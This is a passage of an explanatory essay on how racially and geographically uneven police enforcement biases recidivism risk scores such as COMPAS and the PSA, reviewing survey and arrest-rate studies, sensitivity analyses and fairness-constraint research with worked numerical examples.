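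The age result is weaker still, because log loss tends to be lower for rarer characteristics. About 22% of the people in ProPublica's data were under 25, while 45% of those in its two-year file had a recorded rearrest. At those rates, a score that contained no information would have an average log loss about 0.16 higher for rearrest than for age. Coston measured a gap of 0.14, so the difference in rates could account for the whole result. Converting the scores into separate probabilities does not remove that difference.

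A more direct check would be to compare people of the same age. If those with higher COMPAS scores are rearrested more often, the score contains information beyond age.

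## How uneven enforcement biases an accurate prediction

The tests described so far compare scores with arrests because the records contain arrests. A judge worried about public safety wants to know about offenses. Arrests and offenses diverge under differential enforcement, meaning that the chance an offense leads to arrest varies with the place, the type of offense or the person's group. An instrument can then predict arrests accurately for every group and still be wrong about who is more likely to offend.

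### From arrests to offenses

Suppose that police arrest only people who have committed an offense, and that nobody commits more than one during the follow-up period. Then

chance of rearrest = chance of offending × chance of arrest given an offense

Suppose police arrest 50% of offenders in group A and 75% in group B. An instrument gives 1,000 people in each group a 30% risk of rearrest, and police do rearrest 300 of them in each group.

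| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 600 | 400 |
| People whom police rearrest | 300 | 300 |
| Offenders whom police do not arrest | 300 | 100 |

The score is perfectly calibrated to rearrest in both groups. If every other score is too, the regression test shows no difference in intercept or slope, and the groups' calibration lines are identical. Yet 60% of the people with this score in group A offend, compared with 40% in group B. A judge who detained all 2,000 people with this score would jail 600 people from group B who would not have offended, and 400 such people from group A.

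The same arithmetic applies to individuals. Someone with a 40% chance of offending has a 20% chance of rearrest in group A and a 30% chance in group B. An instrument that predicts arrests accurately has to give the person in group B a higher score. More data or a better model would only reproduce this difference more exactly.

Uneven enforcement can also make an accurate score look biased. Among people whom the PSA rated low risk in Cook County, Black defendants were 1.65 times as likely as white defendants to have a new arrest. But if police there were 1.65 times as likely to arrest a Black offender as a white one, the two groups would have offended equally often, and their shared rating would have matched their conduct. An evaluator cannot tell from rearrest data alone whether the gap reflects a difference in offending or in enforcement.

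### What the equation leaves out

Wrongful arrests add a second term:

chance of rearrest = (chance of offending × chance of arrest given an offense) + (chance of not offending × chance of wrongful arrest)

The example barely changes if police wrongly arrest 2% of non-offenders in both groups: a 30% score then corresponds to offending rates of 58% in group A and 38% in group B. If the wrongful arrest rate rises to 5% in group B only, the offending rate there falls to 36%, and the gap widens from 20 points to 23. Wrongful arrests therefore widen the gap when they are more common in the group that police already arrest more readily.

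Repeat offending has the opposite effect. If each offense carries the same separate chance of arrest, q, someone who commits n offenses has at least one arrest with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one person has a 10% chance of arrest for each offense and another has a 5% chance. If each commits one offense, the first is twice as likely to be rearrested. If each commits 20, their chances of at least one arrest are 88% and 64%. A yes-or-no measure of rearrest therefore distorts comparisons between occasional offenders the most, since police will probably arrest a frequent offender at least once even at the lower arrest rate.

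### Outcomes and inputs

Uneven enforcement affects a score through the outcome, because developers fit the formula to rearrest. It also affects the score through the inputs, which include past charges and convictions.

Suppose two people carry the same illegal drug, but police search and charge only one of them. If both later come to court on a new arrest while that charge is pending, the PSA gives the charged person 3 extra points toward the rearrest score, even though both behaved the same way. For someone who already has 2 points, this raises the scaled score from 2 to 4, and the matching rearrest rate in the development data from 15% to 30%. Even if researchers could replace rearrest as the outcome with a perfect record of reoffending, the formula would still use a criminal history that depends on whom the police searched.

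*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how including neighborhood in a model can raise a person's predicted risk when it should lower it. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one in a more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighborhoods differ in policing but hardly at all in conduct, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so the model assigns them a higher risk.

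Their mathematical result gives a rule for when to leave a fact out of a model. If, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the fact goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse, a model trained on arrests will generally predict offending better without it, at least when the model is linear in that fact. The usual advice to include all available data holds if the errors in the arrest record are random noise, but not if they depend on the inputs.

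Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The data contained rearrests but not offenses, so they simulated the offenses under a range of assumptions. A model with age and past arrests predicted the simulated offenses better than one that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, as long as people from those districts offended less than others of the same age and record. If people from those districts offended sufficiently more, adding the district improved the predictions. Police often patrol most where crime is high, so either assumption could be true of a given county, and arrest records cannot show which one is.

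### How supervision can produce arrests

A person's score can also affect the chance that an offense leads to arrest. A court may respond to a high score by ordering drug tests, searches and frequent meetings with an officer, which make offenses easier to detect.

Suppose 40% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers use illegal drugs during the follow-up period. High scorers are supervised closely, and officers detect and arrest half of the users among them but only a quarter of the users among low scorers. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%, so the score appears to separate riskier people from safer ones even though both groups used drugs at the same rate. Close supervision can also have the opposite effect, making an instrument look less accurate than it is by preventing offenses among high scorers. Both biases can occur in the same court, and the rearrest rate reflects only their combined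 effect.

The extra arrests then go on people's records and raise their next scores. If developers refit the formula on cases from courts that already use the instrument, the arrests also affect the new weights. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a similar loop in software that predicts where crime will happen. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and the software uses those arrests to send them back to the same places. Courts that use risk scores could create such a loop, but this example doesn't show how large it would be.

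### Drug and traffic offenses

Drug offenses rarely have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look and whom they search. Surveys that ask people about both their conduct and their arrests are one way to estimate how many offenses don't lead to an arrest.

*Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2015) used a national survey that repeatedly interviewed the same 8,984 young Americans from 1997 to 2009, when they were between 12 and 29. Respondents typed their answers to sensitive questions into a computer, out of the interviewer's sight. The last row of the table is the share with a drug arrest divided by the share who reported a drug offense.

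| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported any drug offense | 57.0% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Reported selling drugs | 16.0% | 19.2% | 22.0% |
| Had a drug arrest | 10.4% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| People with a drug arrest per 100 reporting an offense | 18 | 13 | 11 |

Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to report a drug offense but more likely to have a drug arrest. The crude ratio in the last row doesn't adjust for how often people used or sold drugs, so Mitchell and Caudy also fitted a model that adjusted for earlier drug use, drug sales, other crimes and arrests. Their method compares each person with themselves at other ages, so it can show how the racial gap changes with age but not how large the gap was to begin with.

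The gap between the two groups in the odds of a drug arrest grew by about 13% for every year after age 16. Differences in conduct accounted for only about 15% of that growth. Adding a measure of whether people lived in an inner-city neighborhood with gangs explained no more of it, although living in one raised the odds of arrest by 78%. Mitchell and Caudy regard these results as consistent with racial bias in policing but not as proof of it. Their measure of neighborhoods was weak and could easily have missed differences in how heavily police patrolled them.

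People may also break drug laws in ways that expose them to different risks of arrest. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports survey figures in which Black people made up 13% of past-year cannabis users, 23% of the drug arrests among those users, and 24% of cannabis purchases. Their arrest rate was about twice that of everyone else per user but nearly equal per purchase. Whether enforcement was uneven therefore depends on whether the offense is being a user or making a purchase.

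An earlier study by Ramchand and colleagues, which Mitchell and Caudy review, found that Black users were nearly twice as likely as white users to buy marijuana outdoors and three times as likely to buy it from a stranger. It concluded that these riskier purchases explained only a small part of the difference in arrests. Black adults over 25 also have higher rates of drug dependence than white adults, by about 120% in one national survey, but their drug arrest rate is about 260% higher. Differences in behavior seem to explain some of the arrest gap in this age group, but not most of it.

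Research from Seattle gives more direct evidence of police priorities. Beckett and colleagues surveyed clients of a needle exchange, examined treatment records and watched two open-air drug markets. According to Mitchell and Caudy, the study found that Black people made up a larger share of arrests than of users for marijuana, methamphetamine and crack. The researchers attributed the disparity largely to a police focus on crack, and much less to whether people had somewhere private to use drugs.

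Police stops can also have little to do with drug use. *Racial and ethnic disparities in “stop-and-frisk” experience among young sexual minority men* covers men in New York City who were first interviewed mainly in 2014 and 2015. Among white respondents, 41% of recent marijuana users reported a police stop in the past year, compared with 17% of non-users. Among Black and Hispanic respondents, 38% of users and 31% of non-users reported one. The sample is narrow and a stop is not an arrest, but police can find drugs by searching someone they stop.

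Changes in the law also affect how many people are arrested. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* compares 43 states between 2008 and 2019. In states that legalized cannabis, the possession arrest rate fell by 94% for Black adults and 92% for white adults. In states that only decriminalized it, the rates fell by 55% and 53%, respectively. In states that did neither, Black adults' arrest rate rose from 4.0 to 4.5 times that of white adults. A possession conviction from 2008 can still add points to a risk score in a state where the same conduct is now legal.

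There is less evidence on traffic offenses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research by Cai and colleagues, who used mobile phone movement to measure actual speeding and found that ticketing still varied between neighborhoods. Most recidivism studies leave out ordinary tickets, so drunk driving matters more for risk scores. National survey data show that Black and Hispanic men are more likely than white men to be arrested for it.

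### The effect on four instruments

The survey data on drunk driving come from *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023). In that paper, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues estimated how much uneven enforcement adds to four risk scores. They took a random sample of 10,000 people from arrest records in Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 and calculated each person's scores. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense, and found little difference in their scores.

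The next step was to estimate the offenses that had not led to an arrest. For each type of offense and each group defined by age, sex and race, they used

number of offenses = number of arrests / arrest rate

If 5% of offenses lead to arrest, 100 arrests imply 2,000 offenses. If 10% do, they imply 1,000. Zilka and colleagues drew the arrest rates for drugs and drunk driving from a national survey in which people report their own conduct, and the rates for violent, sexual and property offenses from a survey of crime victims. They distributed the undetected offenses at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offense, and then matched people on their total offending.

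The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded those of matched white people, as a percentage of each scale's range.

| Instrument | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, rearrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, violent rearrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |

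These are differences in score, not in the chance of rearrest. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point, as if one Black person in three scored a full point higher than a white person with the same history of offending. That could change the recommendation for some defendants, but not for most. On the PSA's rearrest scale, counting undetected offenses widened the gap by 7 to 8 percentage points among men but only 2 to 4 among women, whose arrest rates in the survey differed less by race.

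The simulation isolates the effect of the inputs by comparing the scores of people with the same simulated past. It does not test whether those people reoffend. It also does not prove that enforcement in Harris County was uneven, because its arrest rates came from national surveys. When those rates differ by race, matching people on offenses instead of arrests is bound to change the gap in scores. The simulation estimates the size of the gap between Black and white people, which persisted when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions.

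The results for Hispanic people are much less reliable. The gap between their scores and those of non-Hispanic white people stayed below 1% of the range of each of the four scales after the simulation. But the victim survey had too few Hispanic people to estimate their arrest rates, so Zilka and colleagues used white people's rates for violent and property offenses, which may be why the gap stayed small.

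### Violent offenses

Many researchers, including Skeem and Lowenkamp, consider arrests for violence a better measure of conduct because police have less discretion over them. The racial mix of people arrested for violence also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined that assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The study included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and measured how often police made an arrest.

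| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

Police arrested white offenders more often for every offense studied, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Within states, arrest rates were similar for murder and rape, where the average gap shrank to 2 percentage points. The gap was 6 points for each kind of assault and 11 for robbery.

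Much of the remaining difference came from where the offenses took place. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of all simple assaults by Black offenders in Tennessee and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate created a large racial gap in arrest rates statewide.

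As a simplified example, suppose each city had 1,000 assaults, with these racial shares, and its police treated Black and white offenders the same. Across the two cities, police would still arrest 37% of Black offenders and 48% of white offenders.

Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures, as its arrest rate was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. South Carolina's main cities did not differ from their surroundings in this way, but police agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates. Even within agencies, arrest rates were generally somewhat higher for white offenders.

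Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving assaults and robberies when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The data don't cover effort or cooperation in enough detail to decide between the two explanations. Differences in how agencies record crimes, or in laws that require an arrest for domestic violence, could also contribute.

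A single figure for the effect of the offender's race is misleading because arrest rates also vary with the victim's race. For aggravated assault, the arrest rate was 62% when the offender and victim were both white, 43% when both were Black, and 51% when one was Black and the other white, regardless of which was the offender. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted regressions that accounted for the weapon, injuries, location and other details. The estimated effect of the offender's race on arrest for assault was small, and its size, and sometimes its direction, depended on which incidents they gave more weight. They concluded that the estimate should not be interpreted as the causal effect of race.

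A study by Lantz and Wenger, which Fogliato and colleagues discuss, compared more closely matched offenders by looking at crimes that Black and white people committed together. In those incidents, Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested than their white partners. Police could therefore treat Black suspects more harshly within an incident even while solving a smaller share of the crimes that Black people commit.

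All of these rates apply only to crimes the police knew about. The full chance of arrest is

chance that police learn of the offense × chance that they make an arrest once they know

In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. As a hypothetical example, if victims reported 40% of aggravated assaults by white offenders and 50% of those by Black offenders, the arrest rates of 62% and 44% for reported assaults would fall to 25% and 22% of all such assaults. Most of the gap would disappear. Fogliato and colleagues note that reporting is generally higher when the victim is Black, so the real gap may well be smaller than the one in police records.

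The study has other limits. The 16 states do not include California, Texas, Florida or New York, and some agencies may not have reported every incident. The data count most Hispanic people as white and do not identify wrongful arrests. Fogliato and colleagues also excluded cases that police closed without an arrest, for example because the suspect had died or the victim would not cooperate. These cases made up about 20% of rapes.

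### Which way the bias runs

The findings on violence reverse the original example for some offenses. Suppose a score correctly predicts a 10% chance of arrest for aggravated assault in both racial groups, and offenses lead to arrest at the rates found in police records. The chance of offending would then be 23% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants. For drug offenses, where police seem more likely to arrest Black offenders, equal scores would instead mean that Black defendants offend less than white defendants. A general rearrest score combines both kinds of arrest, so its net error depends on the local mix of offenses and on which offenses the police pursue.

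Uneven enforcement can distort comparisons between places and types of offense, as well as between races. A person with a 40% chance of committing a simple assault would have about a 22% chance of arrest for it in Nashville and a 10% chance in Memphis. An instrument built on data from both cities would tend to understate reoffending in Memphis. Rape leads to an arrest much less often than aggravated assault does, so rearrest data also make people who commit sexual offenses look safer than people who commit assaults just as often. These differences in arrest rates also affect criminal histories, which omit most of the offenses that police failed to solve.

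Even when officials deliberately discriminate against a group, the resulting prediction is not always biased against that group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) analyzes police searches and shows that the result depends on how the data account for people whom officers did not search. Suppose police stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians. They search 100 of the white pedestrians, all on strong suspicion, and find contraband on 30. They search 200 of the Black pedestrians, many on weak suspicion, and find contraband on 40.

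| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband found, as a share of people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Contraband found, as a share of people stopped | 3% | 4% |

An algorithm trained only on the people searched would rate Black pedestrians as less risky, and the more indiscriminately police searched them, the lower it would rate their risk. An algorithm trained on everyone stopped would rate Black pedestrians as more risky if it treated people who weren't searched as carrying nothing. Rearrest data resemble the second case, because a released person whose offense goes undetected is recorded as not reoffending. Rambachan and Roth's result therefore gives little reassurance about biased arrests. It applies more directly to people whom judges detained, whose outcomes are missing.

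Recent work has more often restated this problem than measured it. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics at a workshop in the United Kingdom to consider 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that returned a form on predicting individuals' risk rated this use unacceptable, and they objected to its premise rather than to how police might carry it out. The workshop recorded opinions about policing, not arrest rates or court decisions, but it suggests that better calibration to arrests would not have satisfied these groups.

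*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that recorded recidivism in the COMPAS data is 12 to 19 percentage points higher for Black people than for otherwise similar white people. It treats this gap as a strong indication of bias in arrests, partly because another study found a gap of about 11 points in pretrial detention, but it acknowledges that the similarity is not conclusive. The evidence is weaker than "strong indication" suggests, because different officials make detention and arrest decisions, and gaps of similar size can have different causes. The gap in recorded recidivism could come from differences in the chance of offending, the chance of arrest or both, and the COMPAS data do not measure either one separately.

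## Checking whether conclusions survive biased arrest data

Evaluators who cannot observe offending can still check how much a conclusion depends on arrest records. They can repeat the test with an outcome that depends less on the police, or calculate how unevenly police would have to detect offenses before the conclusion changed.

### Outcomes that depend less on the police

Using convictions instead of arrests to measure reoffending is the obvious alternative, but it helps least. It removes some wrongful arrests but still misses offenders whom police never caught. Suppose police arrest 50% of offenders in one group and 75% in another, and courts convict 60% of those arrested in each. Then 30% and 45% of offenders are convicted, so the second group's rate is still one and a half times the first's. As *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*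 (2021) points out, the vast majority of cases end in a negotiated guilty plea, so a conviction also may not establish what someone did.

Courts record missed hearings themselves, so data on failure to appear do not depend on an officer discovering anything. But these data can only test a score that predicts failure to appear, and that score still uses charges and convictions as inputs. Court records also have faults, as the Pennington County data showed.

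Surveys can cover offenses that police never learned about. Self-report surveys ask about drug use and drunk driving, but people may hide or exaggerate what they did, and many people who are in jail or destitute are missed. Victim surveys cover violence and theft but not drug offenses, and they record the offender's race as the victim perceived it. Zilka and colleagues, who used both kinds of survey, add that national figures may not be accurate for a single county.

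Neither kind of survey includes risk scores, so researchers can use surveys to estimate detection rates for whole groups, but not to replace rearrest as the outcome when validating an instrument. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people when measuring it for everyone is too expensive. A court could do this by offering confidential interviews to a few hundred of the people it has scored, although people on bail have good reason not to admit to a crime.

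The most common check uses arrests for violence, which evaluators can link to scores, but these arrests are rare. If 3% of 1,000 people have such an arrest, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%, so a study of that size could easily miss an important difference between groups.

### How much hidden offending would change a result

A sensitivity analysis measures how a result would change under different assumptions about what is missing from the data. In the earlier example, a court released 1,000 people, and police rearrested 300 of them. Suppose another 100 of those released offended without being caught, and the instrument had labelled 60 of these 100 high risk.

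| | Offended | Did not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Not labelled high risk | 140 | 460 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate falls from 28.6% to 23.3% (140 out of 600), because 60 of the apparent false positives were correct predictions. The false negative rate rises from 33.3% to 35% (140 out of 400).

Nobody knows how many of the hidden offenders the instrument had labelled high risk, so the evaluator should also try the extremes.

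| | Arrests only | None of the 100 labelled high risk | 60 labelled high risk | All 100 labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 28.6% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| False negative rate | 33.3% | 50% | 35% | 25% |

The instrument labelled two-thirds of the offenders police caught as high risk. Counting the hidden offenders would lower the false negative rate only if the instrument labelled more than two-thirds of them high risk. That is unlikely if people who avoid arrest also have shorter records and therefore lower scores, so the true false negative rate would probably be higher than the published one.

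For a comparison between groups, the evaluator can calculate a tipping point. Leaving aside wrongful arrests and repeat offenses, two groups with the same score offend equally often when

chance of arrest in group B / chance of arrest in group A = rearrest rate in group B / rearrest rate in group A

For people whom the PSA rated low risk in Cook County, the tipping point is 1.65, meaning that the racial gap in rearrests would disappear if Black offenders were 1.65 times as likely to be arrested as white offenders. Crude survey figures for young Americans suggest that Black drug offenders are about 1.7 times as likely to be arrested as white ones. Uneven enforcement could therefore explain the whole Cook County gap if every rearrest were for drugs, but not if many were for assault. In Kentucky, 13.0% of white and 11.9% of Black defendants rated medium risk had a new arrest. That finding would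 reverse if police were just over 9% more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one, a difference too small for any evaluator to rule out.

### COMPAS with hidden offenders

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out the limits of such calculations and applied them to COMPAS. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that police arrested nobody wrongly and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. The reoffenders whom police miss in the model are therefore all white, and their number represents how many more reoffenders police miss among white defendants than among Black defendants. The paper's supplement drops the assumption about Black defendants.

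In ProPublica's original data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. Defenders of COMPAS had attributed its unequal error rates to the difference in rearrest rates, so one might expect equal reoffending to remove the disparity.

It does not. Let α be the hidden offenders' share of all white defendants. Then

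lowest possible false positive rate = (share labelled high risk and not rearrested − α) / (share not rearrested − α)

highest possible false positive rate = share labelled high risk and not rearrested / (share not rearrested − α)

The false positive rate is lowest if all the hidden offenders had high scores and highest if none did. The middle column shows the results of applying these limits, and the matching limits for false negatives, to the published rates.

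| | White, arrests only | White, with 12% hidden offenders | Black, arrests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 5% to 29% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 37% to 60% | 28.0% |

Neither range reaches the rate for Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if at most 23% of the hidden offenders had high scores, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if at least 52% did, so the two gaps cannot both narrow. The paper's rates match ProPublica's uncorrected file, but repeating the calculation with Barenstein's corrected rates leads to the same conclusion.

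The finding most favorable to COMPAS, that the same score goes with similar rearrest rates in both groups, is more sensitive to biased arrest data. Fogliato and colleagues found that the regression test of this finding might fail if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, and would fail at 7% whatever scores those defendants had. Since 39% of white defendants were rearrested, the 7% figure would mean that police missed about 15% of white reoffenders. COMPAS would then understate white defendants' risk of offending relative to Black defendants'.

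A second test, which compares the groups decile by decile, failed with only 20 hidden offenders if all of them were in decile 8. When the hidden offenders in each decile were limited to a tenth of the white defendants rearrested there, it failed with 30. These small numbers are less alarming than they look because they depend on the hidden offenders being where they affect the test most, and because a statistically significant difference can still be small. The 7% result is stronger evidence because it holds wherever the hidden offenders are.

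Hidden offending also makes the ranking uncertain. The AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% were hidden offenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

The method can also cast doubt on a finding of bias. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its tool appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and found the same problem. But if police had missed just 6.9% of the white people who reoffended, the scores could have been equally accurate for both groups. The commission would need to be confident that the arrest data were right before lowering white people's scores to match them, because doing so would widen the racial gap in scores.

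All of these results depend on the assumption that police miss more white offenders than Black ones. Police records suggest the opposite for assault and robbery, so an evaluator concerned with violence should run the analysis under both assumptions.

### Later methods

Zilka and colleagues later applied the same idea to the inputs when they estimated how far uneven enforcement widens the gap between Black and white people's scores. They could not measure how many undetected offenses were committed by people who already had an arrest record, or how closely those offenses followed past arrests, so they tried a range of values for both. The gap changed little. They also multiplied the arrest rates for Black offenders by five, which doubled the gap on the PSA's rearrest scale from 7% to 14% of its range.

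*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) returns to the example in which arrests depend on both behavior and neighborhood, but the data include only arrests and neighborhood. A Bayesian model can estimate the unrecorded behavior, but only by assuming how behavior leads to arrest. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

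Coston offers a test that uses several imperfect outcomes together. For each person, it ranks the score's errors, from smallest to largest, in predicting acceptable outcomes, such as rearrest and conviction, and an unacceptable one, such as race. If the score predicts race no better or worse than three acceptable outcomes, race should have an average rank of 2.5 out of 4. A significantly higher average means that the score predicts race worse than it predicts the acceptable outcomes. The test needs no record of offending, but the acceptable outcomes may all share the same bias. If they all begin with an arrest, adding more of them does little to reveal uneven enforcement. As in the comparison with age, an outcome's rarity affects the errors, so including violent arrest would make the test easier to pass.

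### Leaving out low-level arrests

A jurisdiction that suspects bias in its arrest data can also change the instrument, for example by removing the inputs most exposed to police discretion. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* describes a tool trained without race, zip code, marital status, employment history, juvenile records, or arrests for misdemeanors and other minor offenses. Bias can remain, according to the paper, if the removed inputs are related to the ones the tool keeps.

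Removing the PSA's point for a misdemeanor conviction would not be enough. A pending charge adds 3 points to the rearrest score, whether it is for marijuana or robbery, so removing the misdemeanor point would matter more if only serious pending charges counted.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether dropping inputs helps by using medical data, which covered both spending on care, the recorded outcome, and patients' health, the outcome that mattered. They trained two models to predict spending and used each to choose patients for extra care. The model without demographics and past spending selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places were available, and it enrolled more Black patients. This result is a reason to consider leaving inputs out of recidivism models, but it doesn't prove that doing so would help, because courts have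 no comparable record of offending.

Another option is to leave low-level arrests out of the outcome. Counting undetected offenses widened the racial gap more on the PSA's rearrest scale than on its violence scale, and Zilka and colleagues suggest that drug and drunk-driving arrests explain the difference. But a narrower outcome gives developers fewer cases to learn from.

### Adjusting scores by group

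An evaluator who knew how likely police were to arrest an offender in each group could estimate offending by dividing each group's predicted arrest rate by that probability. No court has reliable local figures for these probabilities. The adjustment would also have to go in opposite directions for drugs and assault, so a single correction for all rearrests could make some predictions worse. Explicitly using race in a formula also raises legal problems.

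Computer scientists more often constrain a model so that its labels meet a standard of equality between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a model can meet such a standard on the recorded outcomes and violate it on the true ones. Suppose two groups each have the original table of 1,000 people, with 300 rearrests, so their recorded error rates are identical. If one group includes the 100 hidden offenders and the other includes none, the actual false positive rates are 23.3% and 28.6%, respectively.

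Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai defend fairness constraints in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that ordinary models amplify the racial bias in the COMPAS data, and that a constraint need not reduce the accuracy that matters, because the accuracy it gives up is in predicting biased arrests.

They started with 60,789 COMPAS scores and compared Black people with everyone else, using three methods meant to isolate the effect of race. The first gave more weight to people whose characteristics were underrepresented in their group, the second matched similar people and discarded the rest, and the third used many decision trees to find groups of similar people. Under these methods, Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

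This gap is in COMPAS scores, not rearrests, so it cannot show that arrests are biased. One passage in the article mistakenly calls it a gap in recidivism rates. The gap is also not clearly an effect of race, because the article's list of variables contains no prior arrests or convictions, even though the text says that the analysis controlled for criminal history. The list does include a recommended supervision level, which presumably depends on the score and so should not be held constant. The data also pool three COMPAS scales, so the observations come from only about 20,000 assessments.

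A more basic problem is that the 12% to 19% gap measures differences in inputs that the analysis did not hold constant. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that the COMPAS formula does not use race. Two people who gave the same answers and belonged to the same norm group would get the same score, so holding every input constant would leave no gap.

The evidence that models amplify bias has a similar problem. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the data, it labeled Black people high risk at 2.66 times the rate of others. But the data contain the output of COMPAS, not the cases its developers used to build it, so the comparison cannot show that COMPAS amplified bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that their test concerns common models in general.

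Turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels can also create this kind of amplification by itself. Suppose 60% of people with a certain fact on their record have high scores, compared with 30% of people without it. Half of group X and a fifth of group Y have the fact, so 45% of X and 36% of Y have high scores, a ratio of 1.25. If a model predicts these probabilities correctly but labels people as high-scoring only when their probability is above 50%, it labels everyone with the fact and nobody else. That is 50% of X and 20% of Y, a ratio of 2.5.

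The two constraints had very different effects. One required the model to label equal shares of each group low risk, and the other required equal error rates across groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai checked the resulting labels against rearrests for 1,244 people from the corrected ProPublica data. The rates below, calculated from their counts, show each model before and after the constraint. Their own tables treat a low-risk label as the "positive" result.

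| Constraint and group | Labelled high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, Black | 35% → 2% | 18% → 1% | 41% → 95% | 73% → 59% |
| Equal shares, others | 13% → 1% | 6% → under 1% | 69% → 96% | 76% → 72% |
| Equal error rates, Black | 48% → 25% | 27% → 8% | 24% → 51% | 75% → 74% |
| Equal error rates, others | 22% → 10% | 10% → 3% | 50% → 72% | 78% → 78% |

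Under the first constraint, the model produced equality by labelling almost everyone low risk. It flagged only 20 of the 441 people who were rearrested, so biased arrests cannot be the only reason it looks inaccurate. The second constraint supports the argument better, because accuracy barely fell. But the model made fewer false alarms and missed more of the people who were rearrested, and its error rates on rearrest were still far from equal. Even the unconstrained models were more accurate than the 66% to 68% that other studies found for the same county, so the counts need checking before anyone relies on them.

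Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little, depending on how biased the arrests are. In their test data, 42% of Black people and 29% of others had a new arrest. At the tipping point, where the two groups would have offended equally often, police would be about one and a half times as likely to arrest a Black offender as any other offender. A disparity that large is plausible for drug offenses, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts need to predict violent crime.

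### The case for trusting violent arrests

Skeem and Lowenkamp also gave priority to violence, but they trusted arrests to measure it. Defenders of this choice argue that police have limited discretion in arrests for violence and that these arrests match victims' descriptions of offenders. They also cite several studies in which police arrested Black violent offenders less often than white ones, as Fogliato and colleagues note in the 2021 study of violent incidents. The criminologists Beck and Blumstein concluded from such evidence that violent arrests could be an almost unbiased measure of who commits violence.

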